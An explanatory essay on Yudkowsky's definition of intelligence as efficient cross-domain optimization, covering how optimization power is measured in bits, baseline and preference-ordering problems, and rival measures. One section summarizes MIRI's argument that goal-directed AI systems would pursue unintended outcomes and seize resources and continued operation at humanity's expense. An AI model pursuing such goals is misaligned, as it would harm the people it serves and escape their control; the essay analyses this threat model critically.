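# Optimization power as a definition of intelligence, and the preference ordering it presupposes

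## What Yudkowsky's definition says and why it was proposed

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky defined intelligence as the ability to steer events toward outcomes that rank high in a preference ordering, using few resources and across many kinds of problems. Yudkowsky writes about artificial intelligence and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. He calls the steering part of the definition "optimization power" and measures it in bits.

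In his October 2008 post *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky illustrates steering with a friend driving a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict whether the car will go left, right or straight on at each junction, but he can confidently predict where it will stop, because he knows where the friend is trying to go and trusts the friend to get there. If the friend lived on the other side of town, every turn would be different, but the car would still end up at the airport.

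In the example of the drive, the friend is the *agent*, which does the steering. Yudkowsky more often writes "optimization process", partly to include natural selection and partly because many feats are not the work of a single agent. A nuclear power plant, for example, takes a whole economy and a history of science. The *outcome space* is the set of all results that count as possible, here every place the car might be an hour from now. A *preference ordering* ranks those results from worse to better. Here the right terminal ranks above the wrong one, which ranks above a traffic jam across town.

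A ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another, so the wrong terminal could be nearly as good as the right one or nearly worthless. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number so that the size of a difference means something, although the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. The size of the differences matters when outcomes are uncertain. If one road leads for certain to the wrong terminal, and another leads either to the right terminal or into the jam, the ranking alone isn't enough to choose between them.

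The *baseline* is the count or probability distribution that gives the likelihood of each outcome without any steering, for instance if the friend tossed a coin at each junction. Very few coin-toss drives end at the airport, and optimization power measures that rarity. A target that chance would hit once in a million tries corresponds to about 20 bits. *Goal-directedness* is the property of acting to bring about particular outcomes and adjusting when circumstances change. The friend has it if he finds another route when a road is closed. It is a fact about how he behaves, unlike a preference ordering, which is a list that anyone could write down without having met him.

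### How Yudkowsky built the definition

Yudkowsky described intelligence in terms of optimization before he proposed a way to measure optimization power. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he thought "Really Powerful Optimization Process" a more accurate name than "Artificial Intelligence" for the machine he hoped to see built. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay from June 2008, he described the power of a mind as its ability to hit small targets in a large search space, either of possible futures (planning) or of possible designs (invention).

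Yudkowsky proposed the measure in *Optimization*, published on 13 September 2008. He expected people to ask what he meant by intelligence, and he used a Toyota Corolla to explain. The car consists of roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and almost every way of arranging that many atoms yields no vehicle at all. Most of the arrangements that do run are still worse than the Corolla. For example, nearly every rearrangement of the air conditioner's parts gives a car without working air conditioning. The Corolla isn't optimal, since better cars exist, but it is optimized, because its designers had to find a tiny region of the space of possible arrangements to get a working car. Yudkowsky proposed measuring the power of an optimization process by taking all the states that rank at least as high as the one it reached and calculating what share of the whole space they fill. A smaller share means greater power.

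In *Measuring Optimization Power* (27 October), Yudkowsky distinguished the two things needed for the calculation, a preference ordering and a measure over the outcomes. He interpreted the measure as the probability of each outcome without an optimizer, which is the baseline.

Raw optimization power is a poor measure of intelligence. One commenter on the September post pointed out that if time and number of attempts don't count, the "best" method is usually exhaustive search, which tries everything. The economist Robin Hanson asked what distinguished the proposal from wealth and power, since those also let people achieve unlikely things. In *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* (2011), Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran MIRI, wrote that ten billion dollars from Bill Gates would let him achieve far more of his goals in far more places without making him any smarter.

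Yudkowsky's remedy, already in the September post, was to divide optimization power by the resources used. His example was natural selection, which has produced butterflies, something no engineer can yet do, but needed billions of years and millions of species to do it. Natural selection has very high optimization power but uses it so inefficiently that Yudkowsky calls it stupid by human standards.

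The division is rough. Hanson complained that it made little sense, and in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, on 29 October, Yudkowsky himself described a case it handles badly. One mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Their ratios are identical, but because each bit halves the target, the second mind has hit a target about a trillion times smaller with only twice the computation, and it may well be the better design. Yudkowsky called the division "handwaving" and conceded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which the mind that does better with the same resources counts as more intelligent and many pairs of minds cannot be ranked. That seems the right fallback, but it means that bits measure optimization power and that intelligence in the full sense has no comparable unit.

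The remaining condition is breadth. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's job. A human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was narrow like the bee, since it played chess superbly but could do nothing else. Yudkowsky therefore ends his post of 27 October by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

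Natural selection easily meets the breadth condition, since it shaped the bee, the beaver and everything else that bears on the survival of genes. The definition therefore needs breadth to exclude the bee, the beaver and Deep Blue, and efficiency to rank natural selection far below the engineer. Both conditions are matters of degree. Humans don't handle every domain either, and Yudkowsky never required a system to succeed in every conceivable universe.

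### What Yudkowsky wanted to avoid

Yudkowsky shaped much of his definition in response to alternatives he disliked. One was judging machines by how closely they resemble people. A machine passes the Turing test if a judge can't tell its conversation from a human's. He compared this to saying that anything indistinguishable from a bird must be able to fly, which is true but doesn't help anyone build an airplane. He thought IQ tests were no better, and imagined the Wright brothers working from a "Fly-Q" test standardized on the average pigeon. Informal impressions also measure machines against people. People give no credit for solutions they find effortless, even ones a chimpanzee would find hard, so a program that misses something obvious seems to them to have no intelligence at all.

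Another approach was to judge machines by their hardware. Yudkowsky had once heard a senior AI researcher suggest measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. This reminded him of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that programmers should count lines of code as lines spent, not lines produced. Memory and processing power are likewise resources used, so they belong in the denominator of Yudkowsky's ratio.

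A less obvious worry explains why he ranked outcomes and counted them. It would be simpler to equate a system's intelligence with the average utility it achieves. But anyone can add 3 to every number in a utility function, or multiply them all by 5, and still have the same utility function, so the averages of two minds with different utility functions share no scale. Rarity offers a common one. A one-in-a-million result is a one-in-a-million result whether it is a won chess game or a fast transistor layout. (The comparison is of course only as good as the two baselines behind it.)

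Yudkowsky didn't claim that the idea was wholly new. In a catalogue of 71 definitions of intelligence compiled by the AI researcher Shane Legg, he found several from computer scientists that were close to his own. Legg and Marcus Hutter, for example, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The preference ordering in Yudkowsky's definition plays the same role as goals in theirs, but it is easier to overlook than the explicit word "goals".

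Nobody can calculate the number of bits outside small formal problems, a drawback Yudkowsky openly accepted. He compared optimization power to exact probabilistic reasoning, an ideal that practical methods can only approximate.

### Later versions

Muehlhauser made the definition part of MIRI's ordinary vocabulary. His 2011 piece borrows its method from the party game Taboo, in which players describe a thing without using its name. If a reader objects to his use of "intelligence", he will replace the word throughout with "efficient cross-domain optimization", which ends the dispute about the word. In MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (June 2013), he gave the same phrase as the institute's working definition but called it imprecise. He valued it because it rests on performance that outsiders can measure, regardless of the internal process that produces it. In a footnote, he suggested making it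 more precise by scoring an agent over a standard set of possible preferences and environments, with a penalty for resource use; the examiner would then choose the preference orderings.

Yudkowsky himself was less committed to the definition. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), his technical report on whether AI systems could rapidly improve themselves, he presented it as part of his own theory and noted that a choice of definition can't change physical reality. For some purposes he preferred to point at the "smartish stuff coming out of brains" that plays chess, prices bonds and invents guns.

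The latest version comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the book that Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, in the book's online supplement, describes intelligence as two kinds of work, prediction and steering. Prediction has a single standard of success, while the destination of steering can vary from one mind to the next. This account drops the measurement in bits and the division by resources, but it still defines intelligence by its function. Yudkowsky and Soares compare intelligence to engines, a category that includes both rocket engines and hamster wheels because of what they do, although they have almost nothing in common inside.

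### The argument for AI risk

The definition would be a minor curiosity if so much didn't hang on the thing it describes. Yudkowsky and Soares outline their book's case chapter by chapter in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, another page of the supplement. Put together with the opening premise of MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), a public statement of the institute's position, it runs roughly as follows:

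1. If development continues, AI developers will build systems far better than people at steering events.
2. Those systems will be goal-directed.
3. The outcomes they pursue will not be the ones that people intended.
4. They will secure those outcomes more easily by taking resources that people need in order to survive.
5. They will be capable of taking them.

The conclusion is human extinction, or something close to it. Premise 3 relies on the claims that a highly capable mind could have almost any preferences and that human values are too complicated to convey in a simple instruction. Premise 4 is a case of *instrumental convergence*, the claim that most final goals give reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. Yudkowsky observed in his 2013 report that a civilization of flourishing beings and a plan to fill space with two-hundred-meter cheesecakes both take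 matter and energy.

The argument uses a preference ordering from the first premise on, but the ordering's role changes. In premise 1 it can be just a scale for measuring the system. Any ranking will do, whether of chess positions or transistor layouts, and the premise concerns how high the system gets. In premise 2 the ordering has to belong to the system, as a particular ranking that its behavior follows even when circumstances change. Premise 3 compares that ranking with human wishes, and premise 4 generalizes over most of the rankings a system might follow. Premise 5, like premise 1, is about capability.

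MIRI argues for premise 2 separately. Its researchers hold that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same as goal-oriented behavior, by which they mean only that a system persistently changes the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome, with or without human-like desires. Critics doubt that the conclusion rests on this argument, and Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of the book, accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of smuggling their conclusion into the definition of intelligence.

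One reader of the airport post raised a case that bears on whether the definition assumes goals. He observed that a room thermostat set to 20°C allows exactly the same kind of prediction, because he could foresee the temperature without foreseeing when the heating would come on. If a predictable destination were enough to show a goal, the thermostat would have a goal in the sense that the risk argument requires, which is hard to believe.

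Yudkowsky's wording has shifted on whose preference ordering is used. In September 2008 he assigned the ordering, "implicit or explicit", to the optimization process itself, although the Corolla ranked high by the preferences of people who use cars. In 2013 he wrote of "a preference ordering" without saying whose it was, while Muehlhauser wrote that same year of an agent's own preferences. This matters because, if an observer supplied the ordering for the measurement, a high score may be of very little help in predicting what the system will do next.

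## How optimization power is calculated

The calculation has four inputs: the outcome space, the baseline, the preference ordering and the outcome that the system reached. Take every outcome that ranks at least as high as the one reached, add up their baseline probabilities, and count how many halvings it takes to get from 1 down to that total. In symbols, for a reached outcome x and a baseline P:

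OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

In a finite space where every outcome is equally likely, counting is enough:

OP(x) = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as x ÷ number of all outcomes)

Suppose a friend is driving a visitor to the airport, and the route has three forks, so the car can end up in eight places. If the friend tossed a coin at each fork, each place would have a probability of 1/8. The visitor ranks the places from A (best) to H (worst), where A is the right terminal, B is the wrong terminal, and H is a traffic jam across town. The friend takes him to B. Two of the eight places are at least as good as B, so coin tosses would do at least this well with a probability of 1/4. Each halving of the probability counts as one bit, so the drive scores 2 bits.

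The same drive gets a different score under a different preference ordering. A rival who wants the visitor to miss his flight ranks the places in reverse. In his ordering, seven of the eight places are at least as good as B, so the drive scores log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits. A passenger who works at the wrong terminal ranks B first, so for her the drive scores 3 bits. The drive therefore scores 0.19, 2 or 3 bits depending on whose ordering is used, and it has no score without an ordering.

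*Measuring Optimization Power* uses a logarithm because the raw fractions are extremely small. Someone shuffling the letters of a book would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. Logarithms also let scores be added. If the friend makes two separate drives and scores 2 bits on each, coin tosses would match him on both with a probability of 1/16, which is 4 bits. A chess program also gains bits with every game it wins, although nobody thinks more highly of it after its thousandth win. Yudkowsky attributes this to people counting Deep Blue as a single achievement by its programmers, whereas the program has to search for good moves afresh in each game.

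He also relates the measure to entropy, which in physics measures disorder. He imagines a switch that decides whether the world survives, and someone who doesn't know how it is set but can force it to the safe side. Forcing it removes one bit of entropy from the switch. By the second law of thermodynamics, that bit has to go somewhere else, for instance into a photon of waste heat that escapes into space. Total entropy hasn't fallen, but one bit of it has moved from something people care about to something they don't. This move counts as an improvement only under a preference ordering that leaves out the photon.

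The friend can't always be sure where a road leads. Matt MacDermott and a co-author, in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), therefore define the power of an action as the average score of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability under that action:

OP(a) = Σ Pₐ(x) · OP(x)

Suppose the friend can choose between a road that certainly leads to B and one that is equally likely to lead to A or H. The first road scores 2 bits. On the second, A scores 3 bits and H scores 0, because every outcome is at least as good as the worst one, so the average is 1.5 bits.

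A small positive expected score is not a sign of steering, because chance alone can produce one. A friend who really did toss coins would average about 1.09 bits, since no outcome scores below zero and the lucky ones score up to 3. A friend who reliably reached the fourth-best place would score only 1, even though that is slightly better than the typical coin-toss drive.

### The choice of baseline

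The score depends on the baseline and the outcome space as well as the ordering. If the city's planners had sent most roads to the airport, so that coin tosses ended at A half the time and at B a quarter of the time, the same drive to B would score about 0.42 bits instead of 2. If the map instead had eight more equally likely villages, all worse than the traffic jam, only 2 of the 16 places would be at least as good as B, and the score would rise to 3 bits even though the friend drove no better.

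Yudkowsky describes the baseline in two ways. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* he uses simple random selection, because he sees no other absolute standard of how easy a search is. In *Measuring Optimization Power* he asks how probable the outcome would be without optimization. These baselines can give different results. A drop of rain placed at random on a hillside would rarely land in the stream at the bottom, so reaching the stream counts as several bits under the first baseline. It counts as almost none under the second, because rain runs down to the stream without anyone steering it.

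The optimization power measured in a game of solved checkers depends on the choice of baseline. A commenter named David had argued that a climber who goes up a single smooth hill seems less powerful than one who finds the highest peak among many, even if a random draw would be equally unlikely to land on either summit. Yudkowsky replied that a program could now play provably correct checkers from the standard opening. By David's reasoning, he said, checkers must take no optimization power, since the program plays it as deterministically as water runs downhill. He meant this as an absurd consequence, but it follows if the baseline already includes the program, because perfect play is then certain and scores zero bits. If the baseline is random legal moves, perfect play is wildly improbable and scores many bits. To count the program's play as optimization but not the water's flow, Yudkowsky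 has to leave the program out of the baseline and include gravity, and the formula has no rule for deciding what the baseline includes.

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* made a similar point with a taco, which is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. The score omits that difference if every state of the world counts equally, but includes it if the baseline reflects the surroundings. If aimless wandering leads to a taco one time in 16 in Berkeley and one time in a million in the desert, getting one is worth 4 bits in Berkeley and about 20 in the desert. But somebody has to supply those probabilities, and the commenter thought that finding them was the entire problem. Knowing them already means knowing how hard a taco is to get, which is close to what the measure was supposed to reveal.

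Removing the optimizer while leaving everything else alone is also hard. Without the friend, the car stays where it is. The coin-toss baseline keeps him driving and randomizes only his choice of turns, so he still stays on the road and stops at red lights. If he also worked the pedals and the steering wheel at random, he would hit a wall within a minute, and getting as far as the traffic jam would count as many bits of optimization.

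The visitor can't use his own expectations as the baseline either, because he expects to reach the airport. If the friend took a strange turn, the visitor would assume that the friend knew another way. To build the baseline, the visitor has to ignore the fact that the friend is trying to get anywhere, but keep everything else he knows about the city. He can only do this if he already knows which part of the scene is the optimizer. That is easy to tell in a car but not in an ecosystem or an economy, so the formula is better suited to checking a suspected optimizer than to finding one.

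Some readers object to including anyone's expectations in the formula. One argued that the more you learn about an agent's inner workings, the less optimized its results become, so a programmer who wrote an optimization algorithm would have to deny that it optimizes, because he knows what outcome it will reach. Alex Altair, who has worked on the theory of optimization, replied that the figure measures how surprising the outcome would be if no optimizer were present. The programmer can calculate this even though he knows there is an optimizer, and his knowledge of the algorithm won't change the figure. This is a good answer to the programmer's case, but it doesn't settle what a world without an optimizer would look like.

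Yudkowsky goes further than Altair and treats a highly optimized event as strong evidence that an optimizer produced it. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out a flaw in that inference, which also occurs when people misread p-values. The score uses the probability of doing *at least this well* without an optimizer, but the evidence for an optimizer depends on how likely this particular outcome is with one and without one. If any optimizer would have achieved at least 100 bits, then an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries. Likewise, if the friend knows the city and never misses the right terminal, then somebody else was driving the car that stopped at B, even though that outcome scores 2 bits.

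### Search costs and easy problems

Tim Tyler, a commenter on the September 2008 post, raised the objection that exhaustive search gets the best score. Yudkowsky dealt with such cases by dividing the score by the resources used. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who works on AI safety, thought the division wasn't needed to handle them. He had asked for a rigorous version of the measure in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), and in the discussion there he pointed out that the score is assigned to the outcome achieved. Exhaustive search gets the best score only if it has unlimited time. If an AI's owners will destroy it in a year unless it produces something, and it spends the year working through every possibility, it achieves nothing and scores zero.

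In the car example, the exhaustive method is to visit all eight places in turn. This always finds the right terminal, but perhaps after the flight has left. A traveler who ranks outcomes by whether he catches his plane won't rank arriving late first.

Tyler conceded that his objection was largely ineffectual, but said someone still had to state the limits, since ten minutes of exhaustive search would get one score and ten years another. Armstrong answered that this is no problem if the score is for a whole system, including its code, hardware and power supply, and that the definition fails only for an algorithm considered in the abstract. He seems to be right, but then the score can't separate cleverness from resources, and a foolish king will outscore a brilliant peasant because he has more resources.

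Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, raised a harder problem in the comments on *Optimization*. A tiny target in a gigantic space can be trivial to find if the space has a simple structure, such as a smooth slope leading to the best point, while a bigger target in a smaller space may be practically impossible to find if the space has little structure or a misleading one. Another commenter suggested converting the hard space into the terms of the easy one before comparing them. Legg answered that this was always possible, since you could list all the points in order of desirability and pick the first, but whoever made that list would already have solved the problem.

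A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* compared two tasks. The first is to output ten million binary digits that are all the same. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. The second is to output ten million binary digits that make a nice-sounding song when played as a music file. Vastly more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, even though this task takes a composer and the first takes only a few lines of code.

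The comments on *How to measure optimisation power* contain a purer case, which compares two tasks. One is to find, by subtraction, the number that gives a required total when added to a given number. The other is to find true-or-false values for the variables of a logical formula that make the formula true. Computer scientists know of no method that solves every problem of this second kind efficiently, and a machine that could do so would be enormously powerful. But it is easy to choose the two tasks so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed at either, and then a pocket calculator that does the subtraction gets the same score as the machine that solves the formula.

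Yudkowsky responded that such examples confuse how hard a problem feels, how much optimization power goes into solving it, and how intelligent the solver is. People call the string of zeros easy because they see the short program at once and don't notice the work their minds did to find it. A solver that could only try strings at random, with a tester that answered yes or no, would find the zeros harder than the song. The commenter granted this but added that the zeros would be much easier again if the tester gave graded answers, so that the solver could tell when it was getting closer.

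Yudkowsky's position is consistent but limited. The bits show how rare a result is under blind search, but hardly anything worth measuring searches blindly. Legg complained that a very simple algorithm on modest hardware could score extremely high on suitable problems without being a powerful mind in any reasonable sense. Yudkowsky's demand for breadth partly answers this objection, because the program that prints zeros can't do anything else. But testing a broad system also requires a fair set of problems, and the formula for a single outcome doesn't show how to choose one.

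### How much better one outcome is than another

In *How to measure optimisation power*, Armstrong himself objected that the measure captures how hard a solution is to find but not how good it is. An AI might find a solution that is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. He thought such an AI was nothing to fear. One commenter replied that this would mean little improvement was possible in that direction, which isn't the AI's fault. Both have a point. If half of all solutions are already 99 percent as good as the best, one bit of optimization is enough to get at least that close, and the next hundred bits add almost nothing. The number of bits depends only on how the solutions are ordered, so it is the same whether the last step up is huge or negligible.

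The two roads show how expected bits can mislead. Suppose the visitor gives the right terminal (A) 100 points, the wrong terminal (B) 20, and the other six places 15, 10, 8, 5, 2 and 0. Coin tosses would earn him 20 points on average, the same as the road that is certain to lead to B. The road that gambles between A and H would earn 50 on average, but the road to B scores higher in expected bits, 2 to 1.5.

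Yudkowsky fixed this problem for plans by using expected utility. Given a utility function, an observer calculates the share of all possible plans whose expected utility is at least as high as the chosen plan's. The gamble then ranks above the road to B, as it should. But this still measures only how rare such plans are, so it again ignores how much better the chosen plan is than the alternatives. The observer also has to rely on his own probabilities. Yudkowsky noted in *Optimization* that a mind smarter than the observer may have better probabilities, in which case the observer will underestimate it. The main sign of this would be that the mind keeps getting better results than the observer expected from its plans.

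Putting the utilities themselves into the measure is harder, because their zero and unit are arbitrary. In 2012 Altair wanted a constant amount of optimization to make utility grow exponentially, which amounts to measuring utility's percentage growth. But percentages change when the zero moves. MacDermott and his co-author tried measuring every utility upward from the worst outcome. This fixes the zero, but the scores then depend on how bad the worst outcome is. Adding an impossible catastrophe to the list of outcomes would change the score for someone's driving, which it shouldn't.

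In a second post, *Optimisation Measures* (August 2023), they set out what they wanted from a measure that compares the results of an action with a default, which is their term for the baseline. They had six formal requirements:

1. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities produce only small changes in the score.
2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
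3. Adding the same number to every utility leaves it unchanged too.
4. An action with the same expected utility as the default scores zero.
5. An action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
6. The score of a gamble is the average of the scores of its parts, weighted by their probabilities.

Yudkowsky's measure, in its expected form, meets the second, third and sixth requirements and fails the others. It fails the fourth because it gives the road to B 2 bits for doing no better than the default, and the gamble shows that it fails the fifth. It fails the first when outcomes tie in the preference ordering. If the visitor gradually comes to like the third-best place exactly as much as the wrong terminal, the score for reaching the wrong terminal suddenly drops from 2 bits to about 1.4.

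They then proved that a measure meets all six requirements only if it is expected utility in different units. The sixth requirement means that every outcome has its own score and that an action's score is the average of its possible outcomes' scores. The fifth requires these averages to rank all gambles in the same order as expected utility does. The proof then uses a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which implies that two scales that rank all gambles in the same order can differ only in their zero and unit. The outcome scores are therefore the original utilities on a different scale, and the fourth requirement sets the zero at the default. If the gap between A and H is the unit, the gamble scores (50 − 20) ÷ 100, or 0.3, which is correct but adds no information beyond the expected utility.

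The result leaves a small gap, because the unit may depend on the default and the utilities in some subtle way, and a clever choice might produce something interesting. MacDermott and his co-author call their theorem moderately strong evidence against this possibility, which seems fair.

A reader of the post questioned the fourth and fifth requirements. He imagined wanting income and choosing between a menial job and an armed robbery he would get away with, where the job pays more, and asked why the robbery should count as less optimization. One of the authors replied that they might want to give credit only for *useful* optimization, and that somebody who robs people without enjoying it or making much money has done something difficult but not very impressive. The reader wants optimization to measure how hard a result is to bring about, while the authors want it to measure how much good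 the result did by the agent's own standards. Yudkowsky's measure in bits is closer to the reader's.

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who has worked at MIRI, suggested giving up the sixth requirement. His proposal uses a measure of disturbance, which is how far an action moves the probabilities of all outcomes away from the default, whether for better or worse. The paper measures this with KL-divergence, a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. An action's score is the *least* disturbance that would have done as well. Driving to B for certain disturbs the default by 3 bits, since it turns eight equal chances into a certainty, but it scores zero because doing nothing would have been just as good. The gamble between A and H disturbs the default by 2 bits but scores only about 0.46, because a shift in the odds of that size would have brought the same 50 points.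 Only driving to A for certain scores its full 3 bits, because no smaller disturbance would have done as well. For actions that make things worse, the paper adds a matching penalty, equal to the least disturbance needed to get back to where things stood.

Garrabrant's measure meets the first five requirements, but it doesn't score a gamble as the average of its outcomes' scores. If A for certain scores 3 bits and B for certain scores zero, an even chance of the two scores about 0.8 bits instead of the average, 1.5. The measure therefore applies to a whole probability distribution over outcomes and can't be calculated one outcome at a time, as Yudkowsky's formula can. It also needs a utility function and a default, so it still has the problem with baselines.

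John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, found a different way to convert utility into bits, which MacDermott and his co-author examined in their first post. He assigns each outcome a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility. An efficient code gives more probable outcomes shorter descriptions, so each extra point of utility makes an outcome's description one bit shorter. Maximizing expected utility is then exactly equivalent to minimizing the expected length of the description. However, this method doesn't meet the second requirement, because the number of bits depends on the scale used for utility. Driving to A instead of B saves 80 bits if the visitor rates places out of 100, but 8 bits if he rates them out of 10.

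| Drive | Yudkowsky (expected bits) | Expected utility | Garrabrant (bits) | Wentworth (bits saved, against coin tosses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 1.09 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| B for certain | 2 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| A or H, even odds | 1.5 | 50 | 0.46 | 30 |
| A for certain | 3 | 100 | 3 | 80 |

MacDermott and his co-author later wondered whether their search was unnecessary, since a utility function may already be the right measure of optimization. Altair doubts that utilities belong in the subject at all. He sees optimization as the movement of a system's state up an ordering, and he has never needed to attach weights to the ordering to understand it. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, for example, finds the direction that reduces an error figure and moves that way. Utilities become necessary only when a system has to choose between gambles, and Altair reserves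 the word "agent" for systems that do this. If he is right, the two roads were never a fair test of Yudkowsky's formula, because the formula scores where the car stopped, and choosing between uncertain roads requires an agent with a utility function.

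## Who supplies the preference ordering

The drive to the wrong terminal had three different scores because three people ranked the possible destinations differently. The formula works equally well with any ranking, so whoever uses it has to decide whose ranking to use, and there are four candidates.

The preference ordering can come from the system itself. If a friend driving a visitor to the airport believes that the flight leaves from terminal B, he ranks B first and chooses his turns accordingly. The ordering can also come from the system's designer or user, in this case the visitor, who asked for the lift and wants to go to terminal A. A tester can supply one too. A driving examiner could give the friend a ranked list of places and mark him against it, without wanting to go to any of them. Finally, an observer can supply an ordering to describe what he sees. A neighbor who notices the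 car going to B every Friday may say that the friend likes B, and use this to guess where the car will go next week.

These rankings often agree, so it is easy to forget that they are separate, but they differ when something goes wrong. If the friend has misread the ticket, his drive to B is a complete success by his own ranking but not by the visitor's.

A system has a *held ordering* if something inside it represents the ordering and the system uses that representation to choose what it does. A list of destinations in the glove compartment is not a held ordering, because nothing in the car uses it to choose a turn. An *attributed ordering* is one that an observer assigns to a system to describe or predict it. The same ordering can be both, if the neighbor has guessed correctly. But the neighbor's guess could also predict well without being true of the friend, who may not know where he is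 going because he is following a route that somebody else saved in his navigation device. The visitor's and the examiner's rankings are standards for judging the drive, and nobody has to believe that the friend shares them.

Yudkowsky's formula in *Optimization* uses the process's own "implicit or explicit preference ordering". An explicit ordering is written down somewhere in the process, like a table of scores in a program, and the process holds it if it acts on it. An implicit ordering can be one the process holds or one an observer attributes to it. A shopper who always picks the ripest peach but can't explain how holds an ordering in his head, and it guides his choice. Natural selection has an ordering only in the sense that a biologist can summarize its results by ranking genes.

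He left this open because, in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, he wanted observers to be able to recognize intelligence without presuming that a system has a fixed utility function, or any at all. The observer considers many possible utility functions and assigns a very low probability to contrived ones, such as a lottery's preference for 6-39-45-46-48-36 to win. This is a sensible way to approach an unfamiliar machine. But the observer has only attributed the resulting ordering to the machine, and needs further evidence to show that the machine holds it.

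### Orderings set by a tester

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned their definition of intelligence, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which can be any rule that takes everything that has happened so far and produces the next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that answers each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1.
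- E is the set of all environments that follow computable rules and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)), so simple environments count most.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

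An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. Deep Blue scores very low because chess takes a long program to describe and Deep Blue gets little reward in any other environment. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations.

Legg and Hutter's definition puts the preference ordering in the rewards. They reasoned that an agent needs a goal, since otherwise nobody could observe its intelligence. Building a goal into each agent would limit it to that goal, and explaining the goal in words would require more understanding of language than most machines, or dogs, have. So they give the agent a numerical reward that indicates how good its situation is, much as a trainer gives a dog treats. The environment determines when the reward goes up,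 so whoever writes the environment decides what counts as success.

One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two fair coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if he is right. The best policy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time, whereas guessing none or two wins a quarter of the time. If the game paid for wrong guesses instead, the same behavior would still win half the time, but it would be the worst policy, because guessing none or two would win three quarters of the time.

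A high scorer needs no goal of its own beyond responding to reward, and may not represent even that goal, because the formula puts no limits on an agent's internal workings. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, compare agents with AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which always takes the action with the highest expected reward across all these weighted environments. If distant rewards count for little, an agent can score almost as well as AIXI by memorizing what AIXI would do for a certain number of steps. This agent would be a gigantic table of situations and replies, and nothing in the table would rank outcomes. Nobody could build it in practice, and no computer can run AIXI to fill it in.

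A low score can also mean that an agent has different preferences from the tester, not that it lacks ability. Leike and Hutter describe a twin of AIXI that minimizes reward as expertly as AIXI maximizes it. Replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns the minimizer into a maximizer. The twin is as capable as AIXI but gets the lowest possible score because its preference ordering is the opposite of the tester's.

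The tester also has to choose a *reference machine*, which is in effect the programming language for describing the environments. Legg and Hutter thought this choice hardly mattered. Any such machine can imitate any other using a translation program, so switching machines lengthens descriptions by at most the length of the translator. For prediction, this means that a change of machine adds only a limited number of errors, however long the sequence.

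A predictor with bad initial assumptions makes some mistakes and recovers, but Leike and Hutter showed that an agent that acts may be unable to recover. In their example environment, doing nothing at the first step leads to the maximum reward forever, and any other first action leads to zero reward forever. A tester could choose a machine that gives this environment 99.9 percent of the total weight. An agent that never does anything would then score above 0.999, and any agent that starts by doing something would score below 0.001. This choice makes the description of every other environment only about ten bits longer, since 0.001 is roughly 2⁻¹⁰.

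They proved more generally that for any behavior a computer could produce, some reference machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as you like, and they concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". They consider the rigged machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory test of which machines are natural. One proposal is to require short translation programs to and from some standard machine. As Leike repeated in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), this only moves the choice to the standard machine. To avoid the rigged machines, a tester would have to judge which environments deserve weight, so his preferences affect the score through the weights as well as the rewards.

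In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalize to the tasks. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Chollet accepts that the tester has to choose the tasks, and therefore what counts as skill. He, too, calls the value of one range of tasks over another "entirely subjective". He rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale and recommends measuring AI on the range of tasks that humans can handle.

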